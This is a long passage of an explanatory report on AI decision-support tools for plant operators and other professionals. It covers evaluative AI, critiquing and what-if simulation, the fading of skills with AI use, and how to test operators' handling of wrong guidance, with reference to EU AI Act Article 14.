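| The answer and its evidence | 82% | 74% | 0.3 |
| The evidence for the answer only | 59% | 54% | 0.1 |
| The evidence on all three prices | 76% | 53% | 0.6 |

Evidence on all three prices made people better at telling when the model was right. The groups took about the same time, roughly 18 minutes. Evidence without an answer was the least useful, apparently because people struggled to work out what it was evidence for. Many ignored it and judged from the features of the house.

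The advantage depends on how often the model is wrong because, as with many designs that reduce over-reliance, the benefit is in the cases where the tool fails. If the model had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, at least 74% of the judgements would have been right with the recommendation, compared with at most 73% with the evidence on all three prices. We can only calculate limits because someone who disagrees with a wrong model may still choose the wrong one of the other two prices.

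Kornowicz's own experiment was less encouraging. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, given 20 facts such as their age and education. The AI was correct about three quarters of the time. Kornowicz scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

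People with evaluative AI scored 0.23, compared with 0.20 for those who worked alone and 0.17 for those who saw only a recommendation. The differences were not significant (p = 0.15), so evaluative AI may not have made people worse, but there is no sign that it helped. It increased the average time per judgement from 41 to 52 seconds. Only 57 of the 91 people who used it opened all the available evidence in every round.

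Evaluative AI may even have replaced some of their own reasoning. When asked how they had made their decisions, people who worked alone mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the individuals, while the evaluative AI group mentioned 1.6. This is weak evidence, since people with an AI could write about the AI instead. But a tool can leave a decision to someone and still replace much of the reasoning that leads to it.

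The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain their results. For example, Kornowicz's participants had to click to see any evidence, and had 20 facts to consider instead of six. Neither experiment used experts. *Can Less Be More?* (De Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025) compared 11 doctors with 10 medical students in diagnosing and treating forearm fractures in children. The researchers suspect that novices lack the knowledge to test several explanations well when the system is wrong, but found no significant differences and had too few participants to settle the question.

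Balanced evidence can also mislead. In a second experiment by Le and colleagues, the evidence about one house strongly favoured a medium price, but the right answer was high. Every participant who saw evidence on all three prices chose medium.

### Trying an action in a simulation

A what-if tool lets the operator propose an action and see its predicted effects before carrying it out. Layton and colleagues gave all their pilots a tool that calculated the fuel and arrival time for any route they drew. It seems to have helped them compare routes, but it could assess only the routes they thought of. In the headwind case, the tool accounted for the wind, but a pilot who drew only a southern route could compare it with the original route and not with the better one to the north.

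Operators could get more out of such a tool by predicting the result before they run the simulation. If the result surprised them, either their mental model or the simulation would be wrong, and they could find out which by watching how the plant responds. Layton and colleagues did not ask pilots to make predictions first, so their experiment can't show whether this works. Predicting first would take a little longer, and someone has to keep the simulation up to date. The simulation will also give wrong answers if it starts from a wrong diagnosis.

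### What security analysts ask for

People who can ask a language model anything don't have to follow any of these methods. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines what analysts ask for in a security operations centre, where they watch computer networks for signs of a break-in. Over ten months from May 2023, 45 analysts at the company eSentire sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 while they worked. About 31% of the queries concerned computer commands, typically asking what a command did, while 22% asked for help with writing and 11% concerned code.

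Only about 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a statement from the Australian science agency CSIRO, whose researchers analysed the queries, concludes that analysts preferred evidence and context to support their own decisions. This is encouraging, but there are other possible explanations for the low share. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems or the internet, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data, so they had little reason to trust its verdict on a case. It also often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps when asked only to explain a command, so analysts could get a verdict without requesting one.

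Of the 532 conversations with more than one query, 75% ended after two or three queries, so analysts rarely used the model to work through competing explanations at length. Use also varied widely between analysts, and one sent about 600 queries. Singh and colleagues had no data on the speed or accuracy of the investigations, so we don't know whether the analysts' way of working was a good one.

Analysts may work differently when the tool can investigate on its own. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university's security operations centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. They built an AI agent that looks up the evidence on an alert, using read-only access to the centre's systems, and drafts a report. Other analysts used it for the last four months, and in more than 90% of cases they reused its output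 in the report that closed the alert. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time, based on how long they thought the work took by hand.

Banstola and colleagues found that ease of checking mattered most for adoption. The agent presents evidence in the format an analyst would use, and the researchers added screenshots of the pages it looked up. Analysts can therefore check a finding quickly, but they no longer choose where to look first. The high rate of reuse could mean that analysts checked the reports and found them sound, or that they got used to accepting them. Most alerts in such centres are harmless, so a report that labels an alert harmless will usually be right even if nobody has checked it carefully.

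### One low-flow alarm, three ways

An invented example shows how critiquing, evaluative AI and what-if simulation differ in practice. A pump pushes cooling water through a flow meter, then a valve, then a cooler that removes heat from a chemical reactor. The flow is normally 60 cubic metres an hour. An alarm sounds because the meter shows 35. The tool has three possible causes on its list:

| Possible cause | Pump pressure (normally 5.0 bar) | Motor current (normally 40 amps) |
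|---|---|---|
| A blockage beyond the meter | Rises, because the water meets more resistance | Falls, because the pump moves less water |
| A leak between the pump and the meter | Falls, because some water escapes easily | Rises, because the pump moves more water |
| A faulty meter | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The pressure is now 5.8 bar and the current is 34 amps.

With a critiquing system, the operator makes the diagnosis and the tool checks it. For example, an operator remembers that the meter failed last month and enters "faulty meter". The tool displays a warning that a faulty meter would not raise the pump pressure by 0.8 bar. The operator looks at the pressure gauge, works out that something must be resisting the flow, and enters "blockage". The tool lists the two readings it has checked and displays no further warning.

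With evaluative AI, the tool lists the three causes, and the operator asks for the evidence on each. Le and colleagues measured the strength of a piece of evidence with a quantity called weight of evidence:

weight = ln [ P(reading if this is the cause) / P(reading if it is not) ]

Suppose pressure rises in 90% of blockages, but in only 4% of low-flow alarms with another cause. The rise in pressure then has a weight of ln(0.90 / 0.04) = 3.1 in favour of a blockage. For a faulty meter, the figures might be 5% and 61%, which gives a weight of −2.5, so the rise is evidence against a faulty meter. The operator compares the causes and concludes that a blockage is most likely.

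However, the operator shouldn't simply add up the weights. The pressure rose and the current fell for the same reason, so counting both in full would exaggerate the case for a blockage. The model Le and colleagues used assumes that each piece of evidence is independent of the others, which is often untrue in a plant.

The operator also needs to be able to reject the whole list. If the pump were drawing in air, the pressure and the current would probably both fall, which doesn't fit any of the three causes. Evaluative AI would show evidence against each cause, and a critiquing system would point out problems with each in turn. In either case, an operator who understands the pump could realise that the actual cause is missing.

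A what-if simulation is useful once the operator has a plan. The operator suspects that the valve is blocked and considers opening a bypass, a pipe that carries water around the valve. Before running the simulation, the operator predicts that the flow will return to about 60 and the pressure to about 5.0 bar. The simulation gives 58 and 5.1, close enough that the operator opens the bypass. But the flow stays at 35 and the pressure at 5.8.

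The operator wrongly assumed that the blockage was in the valve. The bypass rejoins the main pipe before the cooler, so the cooler itself is probably blocked. The simulation started from the operator's diagnosis, so it was also wrong and could not have revealed the mistake. The operator discovered it by making a specific prediction and comparing it with what the plant did.

### Two minutes to act

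If the reactor will overheat in two minutes, the operator may not have time to diagnose the fault first. In the formaldehyde-plant trial, students without the tool took more than two minutes on average to make their first control action. Licensed operators would probably be faster, but a compulsory 30-second wait would still use up a quarter of their time.

The operator may be able to make the reactor safe without diagnosing the fault. Reducing the supply of chemicals slows the reaction, so the reactor needs less cooling. This helps if there is a blockage or a leak, and if the meter is faulty, the only harm is some lost production. Engineers can look for such holding actions in advance, use what-if simulations to test them against each possible fault, and write them into the emergency procedures. The nuclear operators in the Idaho experiment also put stabilising the plant before diagnosing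 the fault.

Some emergencies have no action that is safe under every diagnosis. For example, a pilot with ice on the aircraft may have to decide quickly whether the wings or the tailplane are affected. In these cases, Sarter and Schroeder's results favour a tool that describes the problem and leaves the response to the pilot, at least if the tool is sometimes wrong and the pilot has practised both responses. The tool could also show the piece of evidence that best distinguishes the possible diagnoses, since the pilot won't have time to read a full list of arguments.

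Critiquing might also work in an emergency if the tool warned only about actions that would make things worse. For example, if the operator of the cooling system were about to stop the pump, the tool could warn that this would cut off the remaining flow. It would take up the operator's time only when it gave a warning. But Guerlain and colleagues did not test their system under this kind of pressure, and a false warning could delay an urgent action.

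Operators have time to compare explanations and test predictions once the reactor is stable, and during the many alarms that are not urgent. If an operator takes 30 seconds to name a likely cause before seeing the tool's diagnosis, doing this for 20 non-urgent alarms would add ten minutes to a shift.

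## What happens to operators' knowledge after months of using AI tools?

Most experiments on AI tools last only a few hours, but operators may work with the same tool for years. Over that time, an experienced operator may lose skills through lack of use, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. A newcomer who has always had the tool may never learn them. Either may also clearly remember the plant as it was before engineers changed it.

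These losses need different tests. Researchers test for faded skills by comparing people with their own earlier performance. For newcomers, it is more useful to compare them with people who learned without the tool. Out-of-date knowledge can be detected only by comparing what the operator believes with the plant's current state.

### Skills that fade

The most direct evidence of fading comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can help by drawing a box on the video around anything that looks like a polyp. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool, and looked only at procedures the doctors did without it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures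 in the three months before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

The 95% confidence interval for this drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the study had no control group. The patients may have differed between the two periods in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, or detection may have been falling anyway.

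Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists in Norway before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across in a total of 5,013 colonoscopies.

| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
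| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before, after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

This doesn't rule out a loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies each in the final period.

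The Polish doctors were also still using the tool on some patients when they worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. They also cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when a tool was on. Doctors might carry that habit into unaided work for a while and then drop it. The Polish situation seems more relevant to a control room, because when a tool fails mid-shift, the operators will have been using it minutes earlier.

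Aviation offers better evidence about reasoning than colonoscopy, which mainly tests how well people search an image. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while varying how much automation they had. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) off.

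The pilots still flew reasonably well by hand. With both systems off, they strayed from only 1 of 48 assigned courses while approaching the airport area, although they missed more of their assigned speeds and altitudes. They had more frequent and serious trouble with the mental work, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. All 16 had trained thoroughly in navigating by radio beacon, but none still practised it without referring to the computer's route.

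The AutoCAMS students showed the opposite pattern. After two hours with an aid they could still diagnose faults, but those whose aid carried out the repairs had become slightly worse at manual control. The students had learned manual control only the day before, while the pilots had practised it for years. Casner and colleagues' results also fit a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Their well-learned hand-eye skills held up, but their memory for procedures and their other mental skills deteriorated significantly.

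About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more during automated flight tended to do worse on the mental tasks when unaided. Operators may therefore keep more of their knowledge if they follow what the automation is doing. But this is a correlation among 16 people, and pilots with weaker skills may find it harder to follow along. The researchers also had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so we don't know how much skill they had lost.

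### Skills that newcomers never acquire

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what people learn when they use an AI tool on unfamiliar work. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Half had an AI assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

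In a summary by Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, the group with the assistant scored 50% on average and the group without it scored 67%. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 marks out of 27 (p = 0.01), which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but large either way. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them to debug. The debugging result is the most worrying one for operators, since much of their job is finding out what has gone wrong.

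The researchers watched screen recordings of the people who had the assistant, and found six ways of using it:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then let it take over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors, again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
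| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without an assistant, and took only a few minutes longer than those who had the assistant write everything. The 86% comes from two people, so it could easily be luck. People also chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn, so telling everyone to work that way might help less than the table suggests. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered months later.

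*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a much larger experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some practised with a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others with a version that used input from teachers and gave hints rather than answers. The rest had only their textbook and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot improved students' grades by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. But when the students lost access, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had AI.

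Students who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same in the exam as those without AI, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, an article from the business school where some of the researchers work. The hints therefore prevented most of the harm, but the large improvement during practice did not lead to higher exam scores. Students who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

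*AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues, 2026) describes similar randomised trials by Liu and colleagues. After working with AI, people did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Of those who had AI, 61% used it mainly to get solutions, and they did worse alone than they had in a test beforehand. Another 27% used it for hints and clarification, and they improved. The two groups had scored about the same in the earlier test, so Kuhn and colleagues conclude that the difference came from how people used the tool. But people with equal scores can still differ in motivation. The finding about giving up matters for operators because an unfamiliar fault can take hours to find.

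### Knowledge that goes out of date

Even an operator who has forgotten nothing can be wrong if the plant has changed. For example, in the cooling system with the blocked cooler, the bypass rejoins the main pipe before the cooler. If engineers later extended the bypass to rejoin after the cooler, opening it while the cooler was blocked might return the meter to its normal 60 cubic metres an hour. An operator who remembered the old pipework would conclude that the reactor was getting its cooling water back, when most of the water was going around the cooler.

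None of the studies above measured this kind of loss, so how an AI tool affects it is a matter of judgement. A tool with current drawings could warn the operator about the new bypass. But operators who can always ask the tool have less reason to study the notice about the change, and they may not discover that their knowledge is out of date until they have to work without it.

The tool's information can also go out of date. If engineers change a turbine's controls but forget to rebuild the GE Vernova assistant's copy of them, the tool and an experienced operator may both describe the old controls, and their agreement will make the mistake harder to notice.

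### How well the evidence fits control rooms

None of these studies followed control-room operators through months of using an AI tool. The airline pilots are the closest match because they are licensed professionals who supervise automation, take over from it, and have to recognise when an instrument is wrong. The endoscopists are also professionals doing real work, but their task is more like spotting a small drift on a trend graph than working out its cause. Endoscopists also practise with every patient, while an operator may go weeks without a serious fault, so operators' skills might fade faster.

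Debugging code is similar to diagnosing a fault in a power station, because both involve reasoning from a symptom back to a cause. However, Shen and Tamkin's programmers spent only about an hour on the whole experiment, and a bug doesn't get worse while someone thinks about it, as a fault in a power station can. The school students have the least in common with operators, although their experiment is among the strongest in design. The 17% from their exam and the 6 points from Poland can't be used as forecasts for a power station.

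A study of operators would need to test them repeatedly without the tool, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is developing measures that could be used for this. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, describes training for grid operators in the laboratory's simulated control room. In earlier sessions with four utilities, a trainer asked operators what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next, and rated their answers from 1 to 5. A newer course is to record which displays operators open after an event and compare them with the best sequence:

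content accuracy = steps in both / (steps in both + extra steps + missing steps)

Suppose the best sequence is the alarm list, grid diagram, generator display and voltage display, but an operator opens the alarm list, generator display, grid diagram and weather map. Three displays match, one is extra and one is missing, so content accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. A separate order score is the length of the longest series of matching displays opened in the right order, ignoring any others in between, divided by the number of matching displays. Here it is 2/3, because the operator opened the generator display before the grid diagram.

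Fallon's team designed these scores to evaluate training. But if operators repeated the exercise every six months with their AI tool off, falling scores could be an early sign that they were forgetting how to investigate. Falling scores would not prove this, since there may be more than one good way to investigate a fault.

Records of how operators use the tool can't replace such tests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that usage data cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Experiments can measure whether people are learning, but only on a small scale.

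### Tools designed to teach

If what people learn depends on how they use a tool, designers could build tools that steer them towards the ways that help them learn more. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using software that decides how much help to give on each question. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) reports that the work has since appeared in a journal.

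Participants chose exercises for fictional people with different goals and health needs. The software could give no help, show a recommendation with an explanation, show only the explanation, or offer advice that people had to click to see. The researchers first assigned these options at random to 142 people, and an algorithm learned from the results which option worked best in each situation. They designed one version of the software to promote correct choices during the task and another to promote correct answers on a later test without help.

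In both main experiments, which had 316 and 964 participants, people who used the version designed for accuracy made more correct choices than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. This was largely because the tool withheld help when the AI was wrong. A plant tool could do the same only if it had a reliable measure of its own uncertainty.

The results for learning were less consistent. In the first experiment, only people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the version that aimed for learning than from the one that aimed for accuracy. Even they learned no more from it than from seeing a recommendation and explanation every time. In the second experiment, learning did not differ significantly between the versions. Buçinca and colleagues think this was partly because they had cut the practice questions from 21 to 15 to make room for a longer test.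 Half of the participants also finished the session in about 14 minutes, which left little time to learn.

However, aiming for both accuracy and learning had no clear disadvantage. In the second experiment, a version that weighted them equally did not differ significantly from the specialised versions on either.

The experiment also showed that people can learn more about a subject while catching fewer of the AI's errors. Among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, those who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw recommendations, but they followed the AI's mistakes more often. The explanations contained true facts about exercise even when they pointed to the wrong choice. Similarly, an operator might learn how a nitrogen control valve works from a clear explanation that wrongly identifies the valve as the cause of a fault.

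A teaching tool is better suited to a simulator than to a live control room, because trainees can make mistakes safely. For the low-flow alarm, the tool might begin by asking what a faulty meter would do to the pump pressure, and point out the pressure gauge if the trainee got it wrong. In later sessions it would give hints only on request, and eventually none. Some weeks later, the trainee would diagnose a new fault without help. This test is essential because Bastani and colleagues' students did very well while they had hints, but no better in the exam than students who had not used AI.

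The evidence for this kind of coaching is promising but indirect. Kuhn and colleagues cite work by Ates in which learners who used designs that made them reflect later did better without AI than learners who got direct AI feedback. Fallon's 12-hour course has a similar structure but uses human trainers. It includes an unguided simulated exercise, then lessons, further exercises and debriefs, and a final case study. Fallon does not yet report how well the course works.

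### What an organisation can do

Practice without the tool has the best support, mainly from studies of pilots. Mengelkoch and colleagues' results suggest that mental skills need more frequent practice than manual ones. US aviation rules reflect this. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years is still allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but after six months without flying is no longer allowed to fly by instruments, which is more mentally demanding. No comparable experiment has established how often plant operators should practise.

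Turning the tool off during real shifts may give operators little practice. If a plant has 40 significant faults a year and five crews, each crew handles about eight. With the tool off on one shift in four, a crew would diagnose about two faults a year unaided. A simulator can provide that many in a morning, including rare and dangerous ones. When an alarm on a real shift isn't urgent, operators could name a likely cause before seeing the tool's diagnosis. This seems a sensible way to practise, but the experiments in which people committed to a judgement first didn't measure skills over months.

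Drills should also include partial failures. In a study by Casner and colleagues, pilots abandoning a landing missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 with both off. Because pilots made similar errors earlier in the flight, the researchers suspect they may not fully understand the automatic throttle when they use it without the autopilot. An AI tool that has lost data from one part of the plant might cause similar trouble, because operators would have to work out which guidance they could still use.

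Some direct evidence supports simulator sessions in which the tool gives wrong guidance. AutoCAMS students who had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis made fewer commission errors later the same day. Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that the sessions should include failures of each of the tool's functions. We don't know how long the benefit lasts, so any schedule for repeating the sessions rests on judgement. Most of the guidance in these sessions should probably be right, because otherwise operators could do well by rejecting all of it. Fallon also describes training in which people sort examples of an AI's correct and incorrect classifications to learn where it tends to fail.

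The case for having operators explain events aloud to colleagues rests mostly on judgement. Rozenblit and Keil's experiments showed that people often find gaps in their understanding when they have to explain something. Buçinca and colleagues note that workers usually learn something when they help each other with difficult decisions. When an operator asks the tool instead of a colleague, both people miss that chance to learn. At the end of a shift, an operator could explain what happened, what caused it and what evidence would prove the explanation wrong. The tool's summary should stay hidden until they finish, or they may just read it out.

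Reviews after incidents also depend on judgement. Operators should write down what they believed at each stage before they see the tool's log, because people can easily misremember having suspected the right answer. Reviewers can then compare those beliefs with the guidance and the plant's records. They should also review some events in which the tool was right, to check whether the operators understood why. A review can also uncover out-of-date knowledge. If an operator took a normal flow reading as proof that the reactor was being cooled because they didn't know about a new bypass, the other crews need to hear about the bypass, and someone should check whether it appears in the tool's copy of the drawings.

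## How should a tool be tested, and what do regulators require?

Developers usually test an AI tool by measuring how often its answers are right. This isn't enough to establish whether the tool is safe to use, because safety also depends on what operators do when the tool is right, when it is wrong, and when it misses a fault and gives no guidance.

Suppose operators at a plant handle 90% of faults correctly by themselves. A new tool diagnoses 950 out of 1,000 faults correctly, and the operators handle 96% of those correctly. It misdiagnoses the other 50, and the operators handle only half of those correctly. In total they now handle 937 faults correctly (912 + 25), up from 900, so a test that reported only the average would show a clear improvement. But if the 50 misdiagnosed faults were no harder than the rest, the operators would have handled 45 of them correctly without the tool, 20 more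 than they do with it. If mishandling one of those 20 can cause an explosion, the average is the wrong way to judge the tool.

Tests should separately measure how operators handle faults that the tool misses. In Bahner and colleagues' study, most of the students who had only been told that the aid could miss a fault overlooked the first one it missed. Testing how they handled the aid's diagnoses would not have predicted this.

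### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, describe a test that keeps good and bad guidance apart. (Woods is the researcher who wrote about machine experts in 1985.) They had 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each review 10 past cases from intensive care, and compared four versions of an AI early warning tool:

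- no AI help
- a percentage showing how likely the AI considered the patient to need emergency attention
- the patient's vital signs, with AI annotations that highlighted the relevant data
- both the percentage and the annotations

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to the patients who turned out to be emergencies and low ratings to the others.

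The AI's predictions were very accurate for some patients and badly misleading for others. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. These results resemble those of the experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept an answer whether or not it was right.

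The percentages describe a score calculated from the ratings, so "120% worse" doesn't mean that participants misjudged more than twice as many patients. If the score reflects the gap between the ratings for emergencies and for other patients, a 100% fall would mean that participants were equally worried about both groups, and a larger fall would mean that they were more worried about the patients who weren't emergencies. In the worst cases, participants did consistently mistake emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

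Separate tests of the nurses and the AI would have suggested that each could cover for the other's weaknesses, since nurses working alone found some of the algorithm's difficult cases easy. But when nurses used the AI, its misleading predictions cancelled out that advantage. Morey and colleagues add that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes, so an organisation can't solve the problem by giving the tool only to experienced staff.

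The study is a good model for testing right and wrong guidance, but a test of a control room tool needs more. The nurses reviewed past cases on a screen, so the patients didn't get worse while the nurses thought. The nurses also couldn't examine the patients, as an operator could take an action to test a diagnosis. Their ratings of concern don't show whether they knew what was wrong.

### A test plan for a control room

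The cooling system can serve as an example again, with a blocked cooler that sets off the low-flow alarm and raises the pump pressure. A full test would put crews in a simulator under five conditions:

| Condition | What the crew gets | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | The usual displays, alarms and procedures | How well crews do unaided, which is the baseline |
| Correct guidance | A diagnosis of a blockage | Whether the tool helps when it is right |
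| Plausible wrong guidance | A diagnosis of a faulty flow meter | Whether crews catch an error that the pump pressure contradicts |
| No guidance | A tool that is running but reports nothing | Whether crews still watch the plant themselves |
| Loss of the tool | A tool that stops working halfway through | Whether crews can carry on without it |

Crews would soon recognise the blocked cooler, so testers need several faults of similar difficulty. They should rotate them so that each appears under every condition for some crews. Otherwise an easy fault could make one condition look better than it is.

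The wrong guidance should be a mistake that the real tool could make, such as using readings from a stuck sensor, choosing the closest match on its list of faults when the true fault is missing, or relying on an outdated copy of the controls. The crew must also be able to discover the mistake through a reading or test action. Otherwise, the test measures only whether the crew happens to distrust the tool.

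In each scenario, testers should ask the crew what caused the problem, what evidence supports that, and what the plant will do next. Actions alone don't show understanding, because a crew that cuts the supply of chemicals may keep the reactor safe while wrongly believing that the flow meter is broken. Testers should use the same wording and timing for everyone, and markers shouldn't know which condition the crew was in. The formaldehyde-plant trial did none of this consistently, which is why its SPAM scores are hard to interpret. Testers could also blank the screens before asking, as in SAGAT.

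Questionnaires about workload and trust are cheaper, but they can miss some effects. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, simulator research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022) compared automation that acts only when the operator agrees with automation that acts unless the operator objects. The second kind sped up some responses but increased workload in some scenarios. Trust ratings did not differ significantly overall, and measures such as brain and heart activity picked up some effects that participants' workload ratings missed.

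Testers should decide in advance what counts as passing. A reasonable rule is that crews do better than the baseline when the tool's guidance is correct, and no worse when the guidance is wrong or missing or the tool is unavailable. The AutoCAMS aid that gave only a diagnosis would probably have failed, because only 8 of 14 students diagnosed the critical fault correctly when the aid was wrong, compared with 13 of 14 students who had no aid. Testers should also repeat the test without the tool after crews have used it for some months, to detect fading skills.

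In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) offers the "wild idea" that a tool could mix good and bad advice at random to keep operators active. Bye works on the Halden project, whose simulator experiments inform much of the research on nuclear control rooms. Mixing in bad advice on a running plant could be dangerous, and operators might stop listening to the tool. In a simulator, the method would resemble the AutoCAMS sessions in which an early wrong diagnosis made students more careful.

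### How many operators a test needs

Eight out of 14 is 57%, but with so few people the true rate could be quite different. A standard formula for the 95% confidence interval is

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share who caught the error, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96. With p = 8/14 and n = 14, the interval runs from about 33% to 79%. The aid might leave two thirds of such students unable to catch the error, or only a fifth. Even the contrast with the unaided students gives a p value of about 0.08 in Fisher's exact test, so it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

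It takes far more people to show that errors are rare. Suppose an owner wants 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of operators would follow a particular wrong diagnosis. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that n operators in a row would all reject the diagnosis is 0.95ⁿ. That chance has to be no more than 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The test therefore needs 59 participants, none of whom follow the diagnosis. A test that allows one failure needs 93 participants, and one that allows two needs 124. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 participants and no failures.

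An acceptable tool can also fail this test. If only 2% of operators would follow the wrong diagnosis, the chance that 59 in a row reject it is 0.98⁵⁹, or about 30%. An owner who requires a perfect score will therefore reject most tools of that quality.

A power station would struggle to reach these numbers because it may have only a few dozen licensed operators. Operators who work as a crew also reach decisions together, so a crew of five counts as one result. Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear experiment had eight crews in each condition. If eight crews all caught a wrong diagnosis, the owner could be 95% confident only that fewer than 31% of crews would miss it. Testing the same crews again doesn't solve the problem, because a crew that has just caught one of the tool's errors will be watching for another.

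A small test is much better for rejecting a tool than for clearing it. If four of eight crews followed the wrong diagnosis, the interval for the true rate would run from about 22% to 78%, and even the low end would be unacceptable for a dangerous fault. So it makes sense to start with a few crews and the errors that seem hardest to catch, and to spend money on a large test only if the small one doesn't rule the tool out. Plants that use the same tool could pool their results. Students could help find obvious design flaws early, but they can't replace operators in the final tests. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) describes plans to compare university students with staff at Idaho National Laboratory, which might show how far results from one group apply to the other.

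Owners also have to decide what to do when the developer updates the tool. Repeating a test with 59 operators after every update is unrealistic. It may help to treat the risk as a product:

chance of acting on wrong guidance = chance that the guidance is wrong × chance that operators follow it when it is wrong

If a tool is wrong 2% of the time and operators follow 5% of its errors, they act on wrong guidance once in every 1,000 diagnoses. After an update, developers can measure the tool's error rate again without operators by running it on stored faults. The share of errors that operators follow may stay roughly the same if the display and the kinds of error don't change. If the new version makes different mistakes or explains them more persuasively, the owner needs to test it with operators again.

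One in 1,000 is still far from what nuclear engineers expect of equipment that controls a plant. Bye puts the required failure rate at around one in a million, and contrasts this with AI developers who are pleased with 94% correct answers. A plant can tolerate a less reliable advisory tool only because its protection systems don't depend on the advice. Morey and colleagues also warn against simply patching each error that a test reveals. No test covers every situation, and a patch can introduce new faults, so they recommend using tests to help people recognise and recover from errors that nobody predicted.

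### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, developers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Developers must also enable these people to "remain aware" of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, especially if it gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

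This requires more than a human's presence, but it does not require evidence that the human understands. It also describes understanding of the AI system rather than of the plant. An operator might know a tool's weaknesses well and still not know enough about pumps to recognise a wrong diagnosis.

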